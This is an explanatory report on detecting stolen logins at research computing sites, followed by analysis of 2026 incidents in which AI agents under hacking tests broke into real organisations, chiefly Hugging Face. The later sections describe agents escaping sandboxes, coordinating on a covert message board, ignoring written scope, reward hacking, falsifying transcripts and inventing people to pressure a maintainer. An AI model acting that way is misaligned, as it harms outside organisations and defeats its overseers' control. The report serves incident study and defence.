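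Staff therefore need further evidence before they lock an account. To raise the chance of theft from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, that evidence would have to be about 97 times more likely if the key was stolen than if it was not. An agent could check whether the new source belongs to a partner institution, or whether the same key was in use elsewhere at the time. It could also message the owner about the login. The message should go to a phone or a separate email address, because a stolen university password may also give access to the owner's email.

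### Early studies at Los Alamos and Dropbox

Much of the research on stolen credentials uses records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events*, released in 2015, covers 58 days on the laboratory's internal network, with 12,425 users and 17,684 computers. Each login record gives the time, the accounts and computers at both ends, the type of login, and whether it succeeded. A red team (testers who imitate attackers) was active during the period, and the laboratory labelled some of the team's logins. Although the data come from a research organisation, they cover Windows office computers and servers, not SSH logins to a supercomputer.

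*Detecting malicious logins as graph anomalies* (2019) describes an early study that judged whole accounts by their activity over several weeks. According to *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021), the study detected 28 per cent of compromised accounts and wrongly flagged one user in 800. At that rate, about 16 innocent people would be flagged on a network with 12,425 users.

Ho and colleagues looked for lateral movement in 15 months of logins at Dropbox, a file-storage company. An alert for every path that had not occurred recently would have produced more than 1,600 alerts a month, many of them caused by staff on call, new employees or people back from a long holiday. Their system, Hopper, instead looks for a chain of logins with two properties that attacks usually share:

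- Someone switches to another person's credentials along the way.
- The chain reaches a machine that the person who started it has not used in the past month.

Hopper traces logins back through the preceding 24 hours to the first machine to find the person who started a chain. It raises an alert if both properties are clear. If the records don't make the credential switch clear, it ranks the chain by how rare its parts are and reports only the most suspicious chains. The ranking multiplies three measures of rarity, so related measures can count the same oddity more than once. This matters less for a ranking than for a probability, but it can still rank a harmless chain near the top.

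Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks, with about nine false alarms a day. One of the attacks it detected was an exercise by Dropbox's red team. The other 326 attacks were simulations that the researchers had added to the records. Half of the 18 misses came from incorrect information about machines or their owners. In the other half, the simulated attacker used only routes that the real user had taken on at least three earlier days.

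Hopper would be harder to use at a research facility. It relies on information about who owns each laptop, which a supercomputing centre often lacks for outside users. It also covers only logins within one organisation. In 2020, an intruder who logged in to Bath from another centre with a researcher's own key would have looked like that researcher, and Bath's records would have shown no switch of credentials.

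### Recent tests show weaker results

Later systems seemed to do well on the Los Alamos data partly because many researchers had made the task easier by leaving out harmless logins. Larroche (2026) put most of them back and retested three well-known detectors in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*. The new test had 702 malicious logins among about 370 million, or roughly one in 526,000.

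The best detector, Argus, had an originally reported average precision of 32.27 per cent. This is the share of alerts that are real, averaged over every possible detection rate. In Larroche's test, the figure fell to 0.09 per cent. Argus was still hundreds of times better than chance, but a team relying on it would have to examine about a thousand false alerts for each real one.

Another common performance measure made the problem hard to see. Argus gave a malicious login a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.4 per cent of the time, but with 370 million harmless logins, the remaining 1.6 per cent means that an average of almost six million of them ranked above each malicious one.

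All the labelled malicious logins in the data belong to one simulated intrusion, and almost all came from the same computer. A system trained on some of them could detect the rest by recognising that computer, without learning anything about credential theft in general. Larroche also points out that a detector can miss many of the logins and still be useful, because staff may need only one good alert to uncover an intrusion.

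In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) used a trained model to choose each step of an investigation and a separate language model only to explain the recommendation to staff. They reported that 91 per cent of the system's detections were correct and that it found 87 per cent of attacks in the last eight days of the Los Alamos data. But according to Larroche, the data contain no malicious logins after day 30 of 58, so it is unclear what these figures measure. The researchers also set the system's trigger, more than 25 logins from one machine in ten seconds, to match the attacks in the data, so an intruder who logged in more slowly would never set it off.

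### Short-lived certificates and second factors

Detection starts after a thief has used a stolen credential, whereas prevention can make the credential useless. If someone copies the private key for a 12-hour certificate at a random moment, the key will work for another six hours on average. A key that users replace once a year would work for about six months, and many SSH keys never expire. Two weeks after the 2020 attacks, UK research-computing staff listed certificates among their options, along with a US supercomputing centre's service that issues temporary keys.

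A second factor, such as a code from a phone, stops a thief who has only the key. In 2020, ARCHER began requiring a key with a passphrase plus a password. This was an improvement, but a program that records typing on a researcher's laptop could capture both the passphrase and the password. SSH also gives administrators no way to enforce passphrases. Sheffield therefore restricted key logins on its internet-facing cluster to people on campus or connected through the university's private network.

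Stronger controls have since become common at the most sensitive sites. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) reports that most national laboratories and classified facilities expose only SSH on their login nodes, usually behind a gateway machine and two-factor authentication.

Logging in through a home institution can help prevent and detect misuse of credentials. Prout and colleagues point out that researchers use their university accounts more often than their supercomputer accounts, so they are more likely to notice misuse. When someone leaves the university, their access to the supercomputer ends too, which removes a dormant credential. Setting this up took work, because only about a third of the institutions in the US login network automatically released the details needed to identify a user. The laboratory also did not make a second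 factor compulsory and expected to keep exempting some accounts for teaching.

None of these measures stops every intruder. Someone who controls a researcher's laptop can wait for the next successful login and use the open session. Someone who steals a certificate authority's signing key can issue certificates for any account. Programs that transfer data overnight have nobody to enter a code, so they need a key that works unattended. NIST recommends restricting such keys to particular source addresses and commands. A stolen copy is then much less useful, and any attempt to use it from another address is a clear warning sign.

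Preventing thefts also makes each remaining alert less likely to indicate one. If a second factor stopped nine in ten thefts in the worked example and harmless logins stayed the same, the chance that a login with both warning signs was a theft would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A facility that introduces second factors should therefore expect a higher share of false alarms from its old login rules, and may find decoys and restricted keys more useful because harmless activity rarely triggers them.

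## What did monitoring catch and miss in the OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website researchers use to share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Monitoring at both companies raised alerts about the agents. The first formal alert at OpenAI came two weeks before the break-in.

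OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access. They could reach only a few services, including Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages. The agents used Artifactory to exchange messages, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They targeted Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

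### Warnings at OpenAI in May and June

Agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory in May, during earlier training runs. On 26 May, some of them used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents going online without permission. Six weeks later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or why it mattered.

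On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a Saturday, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a kind of network scan. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice, but a hacking test naturally produces port sweeps, so staff could easily have mistaken this one for normal activity. At NCSA, too, authorised tests set off many alerts. Scope is a better guide than the type of activity, because the test covers sweeps of the machine an agent has been told to attack but not of the surrounding research network. The responders also had evidence that agents in separate sandboxes were communicating, which no part of the test called for.

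The run continued for another week. During that time, agents installed their own code in Artifactory and kept control of it.

### An outage, a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. An alert the next day led to a second, deeper investigation. Responders found an unauthorised user account, along with code that had been added and could run commands, and concluded that someone had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. They also removed a credential that many research workloads had shared. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory.

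Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, but OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. The repair had closed the route the agents used in June, but all the agents could still reach the same shared service. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, agents reached a public website through it. They had a new message board by that afternoon.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The next alert that OpenAI describes came on 19 July, 11 days after the board appeared. In the meantime, the agents had also broken into Artifactory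 a second time and stolen the key it used to sign administrator credentials.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

The agents first extracted credentials from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. At 16:07, they ran their first command on a production server. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

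Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the detection. A language model triages the company's security telemetry, and correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. Correlation suits an attack that begins quietly. According to SANS, a security-training organisation, each of the agents' early probes looked too minor on its own for staff to escalate.

The system was less successful at getting a person to act. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Two summaries differ on what went wrong. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that several security tools produced signals but nothing combined them during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the AI system did combine them but failed to alert the on-call team.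 Both say the alerts were not treated urgently enough. Hugging Face's listed repairs include paging a responder within minutes of a serious signal on "any day of the week", so weekend cover was probably part of the problem.

The last action that Hugging Face recovered took place at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after its security team had cut off the agents' network access. That was about 58 hours after the agents first stole credentials. Monitoring ended the intrusion, but only after the agents had achieved their main aim of copying private data related to their test.

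Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told law enforcement. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, without yet knowing which model was behind it. It later concluded that the agents had reached no customer content except five datasets apparently connected to the test. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that such findings have limits. For example, some data may have left even if the logs show no bulk copying.

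### How matching credentials linked the two investigations

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Two days later, on a Sunday, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls from accounts that belonged to Artifactory. These are requests to the systems that grant and check permissions. Responders connected the calls to ExploitGym and decided to stop the test, but the agents got much further before they did:

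| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that runs Artifactory |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder with these credentials might be able to interfere with the monitor, although OpenAI does not report that the agents tried. That same day, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found key material that the first group had left behind in the earlier, undetected break-in and used it to regain administrator access.

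In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside company. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion into its own systems. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI discovered it was responsible for that intrusion.

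The credentials alone did not quite prove the connection, since two unrelated intruders can steal the same password. But Hugging Face's evidence also included the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside storage account, which made a coincidence very unlikely. The connection came from comparing records nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. As in the 2020 attacks on European supercomputers, each site held part of the evidence. Facilities could make such connections sooner by privately exchanging addresses and key fingerprints as soon as they suspect an intrusion.

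OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Reconstructing the attack with AI

NCSA took an average of 53 days to investigate an intrusion. Hugging Face says that AI let it do in hours work that would usually take days.

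Hugging Face had unusually good evidence. The agents had used a hijacked machine at another company as their base, and Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from it while they were fighting the intrusion. The staff matched these logs with records from Hugging Face's servers, according to the summary of the technical timeline reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

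The company then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents put the events in order, listed signs of intrusion for staff to look for elsewhere, and identified the credentials involved. They also separated real damage from decoy activity, which was difficult because the log was full of the attacking agents' commentary and test code that looked like malware, as SANS describes.

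Much of the stolen data was also encoded. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials from that ordinary search, an intruder could have kept using the rest. The company also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, which protects against this kind of gap.

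The published reconstruction covers 17,613 actions, according to the replay page for Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The actions span four and a half days, including the two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, or more than five a minute on average.

Hugging Face has made a good case that AI speeds up this work, but the comparison with "days" is its own estimate, and a fast reconstruction can contain errors. METR and Redwood did a similar task, examining about 1,300 long transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of model time. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. One AI classifier, for instance, had trouble distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scoring system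 from attempts to tamper with logs.

An agent may falsify the evidence of what it did. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but in either case an investigator should check an agent's account against logs that the agent cannot write to. Hugging Face could do this because it had its own server records.

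The reconstruction had missed at least one source. In September, outside researchers found a large set of public links that the agents had used to store code during the attack. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* says the researchers decoded more than 80,000 pieces of this code, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had not known about the links, which had been public for over two months, but it recognised their contents as duplicates of material it had already found. It had cancelled the credentials in July.

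### Why hosted models refused the work

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models hosted by their providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Investigating an attack requires submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

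Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported the switch four days after the disclosure. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving Hugging Face.

Providers have no easy way to fix this failure, because an attacker could use an explanation of malicious code to improve the code, and anyone can claim to be investigating an incident. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised having a capable local model checked and ready before an attack. Its staff published a guide, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), within days.

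A provider could instead exempt approved security teams from some filters. The SANS Internet Storm Center considers this insufficient in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." It also recommends that teams planning to use a commercial model test it on real malicious files in advance, because harmless samples might never trigger the filters.

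Supercomputing centres can run a large model more easily than most organisations, but the machine they would use may itself be under attack, as Bath's was in 2020. A centre therefore needs separate hardware for its forensic model, or an agreement to borrow some from a partner. It should also test the model in advance, because downloadable models varied widely in the AIDA experiments.

### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have caught it?

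Since the incident, OpenAI has expanded its use of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an AI system examines an agent's written reasoning and its actions. The monitor looks for behavior such as deception, data theft and attempts to bypass security. OpenAI says that if its current system had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

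This is plausible. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and METR quotes one expressing delight at finding others on the message board. The new board appeared two and a half days before the first theft from Hugging Face, so a monitor could have taken more than a day to notice it and still given the warning that OpenAI describes.

But OpenAI made this judgement about its own product after it knew what to look for. It acknowledges that hindsight improved its searches of old records for this type of behaviour. It does not describe the test behind the claim or give a false-alarm rate. That rate matters because the company has reviewed millions of past runs.

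METR and Redwood did not check the claim, and OpenAI's investigation and response were outside the scope of their review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June but says almost all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Its review therefore provides no independent account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

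OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the breach, and its staff correctly traced the cause but let the agents continue. That decision is the main reason to doubt that a page on 9 or 10 July would have been enough. It would have helped only if someone had responded differently.

OpenAI has changed both its monitor and its rules for responders, who should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule would have helped on 27 June only if staff had counted a real port sweep as a true alarm even during a hacking test. A facility that adopts a similar rule should define in advance what counts as a false alarm. It could also test its monitor on old runs chosen by someone else, some with misbehaviour and some without, and measure how many cases of misbehaviour the monitor misses and how many false alarms it raises.

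### Ordinary security failures or a new kind of threat?

Some security specialists see little new in the incident. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a major failure of security operations. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but gave them access to a shared service that could reach the internet. Designers of web browsers and other sandboxes have long assumed that hostile code will eventually escape, so they add more barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau argues that OpenAI did not plan for such an escape.

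Hugging Face also had ordinary weaknesses that could have helped a human intruder. According to noze's analysis, three of them turned a limited break-in into a serious one. A setup error gave one account full administrator rights over several clusters, a signing key was stored where a compromised program could read it, and a valid key to the company's private network was within reach.

The SANS Internet Storm Center considers the techniques mundane but the autonomy new, and stresses that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. Soon after the disclosure, it advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as possible marketing until someone corroborated it. METR has since independently confirmed that the agents coordinated the attack. The centre also noted that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20 per cent of the tasks in tests such as ExploitGym. By August, OpenAI's models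 had solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks at least once over many attempts. The two figures measure different things, but the later one makes it harder to argue that such agents are weak.

OpenAI draws the opposite lesson from Horatau's. It argues that defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time. Its agents shared discoveries and combined weaknesses that might have looked minor separately. They also found new flaws in Artifactory, so they did more than exploit careless settings. This interpretation serves OpenAI's interests by drawing attention away from its own decisions, but Hugging Face, the victim, reached a similar conclusion. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Hugging Face says that agents let attackers try more routes and replace failed ones faster, and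 leave defenders with more evidence to interpret.

Mostly ordinary failures made this intrusion possible. Better separation of the sandboxes, or a decision to stop the test in June, would probably have prevented it without any new technology. But the agents' speed can make each failure more damaging. In 2020, Bath took 14 hours to assemble a response team. OpenAI's agents went from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access on several clusters in less time than that. A facility that checks alerts on Monday morning might once have caught a weekend intruder who was still exploring, but it can no longer count on this.

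Criminals have also begun to use autonomous agents. In July, the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, according to Fortune. Sysdig then found a version that targets trained AI models, which are expensive to replace and may have no backup.

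## Why do testing agents attack systems outside their scope?

OpenAI's agents attacked real organisations during hacking tests in 2026. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar cases in their own tests that summer. The incidents had three recurring causes: someone set up the boundary around the test wrongly, the agent misjudged what was real or permitted, or the agent saw signs that it should stop and carried on. Most incidents involved more than one cause. These causes need different fixes, since a better firewall repairs a faulty boundary but doesn't improve an agent's judgement.

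### Anthropic's search of its old tests

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its own records for hacking tests in which a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

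All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

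| Model | How it came to attack a real target | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It published a malicious package in a public software library, hoping that the fictional company would install it | Used credentials leaked by one of the 15 outside machines that installed the package to enter a security company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was simulated |
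| Internal research model (one run) | Its assigned target shut down, so it scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |

The earliest cases dated from April. By the time of the report, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A facility whose agent strays onto another organisation's network therefore can't count on that organisation to report it.

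Anthropic's AI-assisted search also missed a fourth incident because it overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering records for METR. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the exercise, but a setup error had disabled the command for giving up. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

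Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

### Where the boundary failed

Anthropic's models got out through a connection that nobody knew was open, while OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown flaws. AISI had deliberately opened a connection so that agents could download tools.

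In late July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer for approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents reused its accounts.

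AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI blocked all users' access to the tested models later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. It had assumed the models' safety training made such instructions unnecessary. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and says it did not revisit that decision soon enough.

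An open boundary only makes an attack possible. Suppose that a share b of test runs has a way out, and that an agent with a way out attacks something beyond its scope with probability a. The share of runs with an attack is then:

r = a × b

Internet access helps explain why Anthropic's and AISI's figures differ so much. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten in 122, or about one in 12. Every AISI run had internet access. Anthropic's total covers every run in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and it doesn't say how many of those runs had a connection. Its low rate may be due more to blocked internet access than to well-behaved agents.

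The probability a also depends on the model. At AISI, Mythos 5 acted outside its scope in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 per cent).

### Agents that misjudged what was real or allowed

Designers of hacking exercises add realistic details, so a convincing website does not by itself prove that a target is real. For this reason, Anthropic argued in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. By September it had changed its mind and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

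The new evidence came mostly from replays. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original run, sometimes after changing what it had seen, and recorded what it did next.

Mythos 5 could recognise a real system when it had no stake in the answer. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly did so for only about 1 per cent. Early in the run it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. It later looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email account, although few exercises would require that.

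Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but assumed that it had permission, because the company was reachable from the exercise network and the name matched. In replays, the model answered yes 75 per cent of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. When asked who had granted the authorisation, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

Evidence about whether it had permission changed this model's behaviour far more than evidence that the company was real. In unaltered replays, the model kept interacting with the real company's site 69 per cent of the time. A registration record for a business several years old barely changed the rate, which fell to 67 per cent. A notice on the site forbidding access lowered it to 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was only reading. A direct note from the operator stopped the interaction completely.

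The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. In July, Anthropic treated the model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. In replays that started from the moment it recognised a real company, however, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so its original decision looks more like luck.

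The agent behaved much better when it had a way to quit. Researchers changed its instructions to say that it could end a task it could no longer complete, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, it then gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 model was also inclined to stop. A working way to quit is an easy precaution to add, and it might have prevented two of the four incidents.

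### Agents that carried on despite the signs

Misjudgement doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Researchers replayed the moment just before it committed to its plan, adding evidence that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged that possibility in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of replays. Anthropic calls this recklessness, a willingness to risk harm for the sake of a narrow task.

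The AISI case is more ambiguous. Errors in some prompts led the agent to believe that no solution existed within its scope, but agents also went outside it in some runs where they had everything they needed. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. That suggests it understood the objection, but AISI can't say whether it thought the people involved were real.

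The agents at OpenAI knew that they were breaking a written limit. According to METR, their instructions allowed them to use only one specified vulnerability for each task and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it. Of 533 agents on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90 per cent took part in the attack, although they recognised that it was out of scope.

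The agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly to help one another and partly to learn how the test was scored. They already knew how to produce a correct answer without doing the task, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject the answer. They hoped to find information in Hugging Face's systems that would help them fool the scorer, but OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind.

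### What training rewarded

OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to reward hacking, or earning the reward for a task in a way its designers did not intend. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied it and received full credit. Another agent had to give a post a particular time stamp but had no tool to do it, so it took full control of the machine and changed the time. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and this kind of probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model.

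METR's review did not cover training, so this part of the account comes from OpenAI alone. An experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight production models tested attacked in any run.

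Flawed exercises can't be the only cause, though. Mythos 5 was among the eight, but it did worse than the others in a simulation based on Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. When training the model, the company had left out some exercises that reward accepting failure, because it suspected they made models lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

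OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

Many of them were working on tasks they could not finish. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Task for task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

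(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The effects of persistence and difficulty are hard to separate, because an agent with an unsolvable task also has the most reason to keep working.

The number of impossible tasks may be well over 198. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, or about 270 to 360, can't be exploited through the permitted vulnerability. If the estimate is right, models must have passed some of these tasks by a forbidden route, which OpenAI's scoring did not check for.

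A research facility could create the same pressure without meaning to. If it tells an agent to get from a login node into a well-protected management zone, the honest result is a report of failure. The instructions should say that this outcome is acceptable.

### How much do instructions help?

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models compromise systems outside their scope during ExploitGym tasks. The company found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with a commercial product's scaffold and standing instructions instead of the brief, generic instructions used for research models.

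This effect is large, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It gives no starting rate or number of runs, and it names ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and that of its coding agent, Codex, in another. OpenAI also changed the scaffold and the instructions together, so the wording may not account for the whole effect. "Can fall" may describe the best result rather than the typical one.

Even a hundredfold reduction in how often agents attack outside their scope may not be enough when many agents run at once. If the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted independently, that reduction would have left about seven, and one was enough to find a way in and share it with the rest. Because the agents influenced one another, the actual reduction could have been larger or smaller.

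Anthropic's replays suggest that the effect of an instruction can also fade quickly. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, at different distances before a harmful action by Mythos 5:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

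The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. A scope statement that appears only at the start of such a run may have little effect by the end, so a scaffold should repeat it, ideally just before any action against a new machine. However, the replays began when the model was already heading toward a harmful action. An instruction present from the start might prevent that.

A written scope also often failed to restrain models in Anthropic's simulations of an exercise that could be solved only by going outside that scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. Anthropic warns against reading these as rates for everyday use, because the AI system that ran the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also took such actions only after correctly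 concluding that the environment was fake.

The wording of a prompt can also affect whether an agent stays in scope. Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". An agent that finds such a claim to be false may start to doubt what else is real, but an order still applies when the connection is open by mistake. Anthropic also wants testers to list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt and to confirm beforehand that the task has a solution.

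### Why did no agent leave its scope at Stanford?

In the ARTEMIS trial on Stanford's network, Lin and colleagues report that no agent went out of scope. The conditions differed from those of the three incidents in several ways:

| | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits | None on where to look | None on use of the internet | One permitted vulnerability per task | Twelve address ranges |
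| Task | Find one flag, sometimes out of reach | Solve one hard exercise, with errors in some prompts | Solve a set task, often impossible | Report any flaws |
| Supervision during the run | Mostly checks of a sample afterwards | General security monitoring | Security alerts | A researcher watching every session, and IT staff watching the network |

The difference in task is probably important. An agent that can report any weakness among 8,000 machines always has useful work left within its scope, whereas one that needs a particular flag may run out of permitted options. The Stanford agents also had no fictional story to misread, because the targets were real and the university had agreed to the test. Their models were older and less able to get around obstacles.

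Lin and colleagues report no cases of agents leaving their scope, so supervision doesn't seem to be what kept them within it, although it would have limited any harm.

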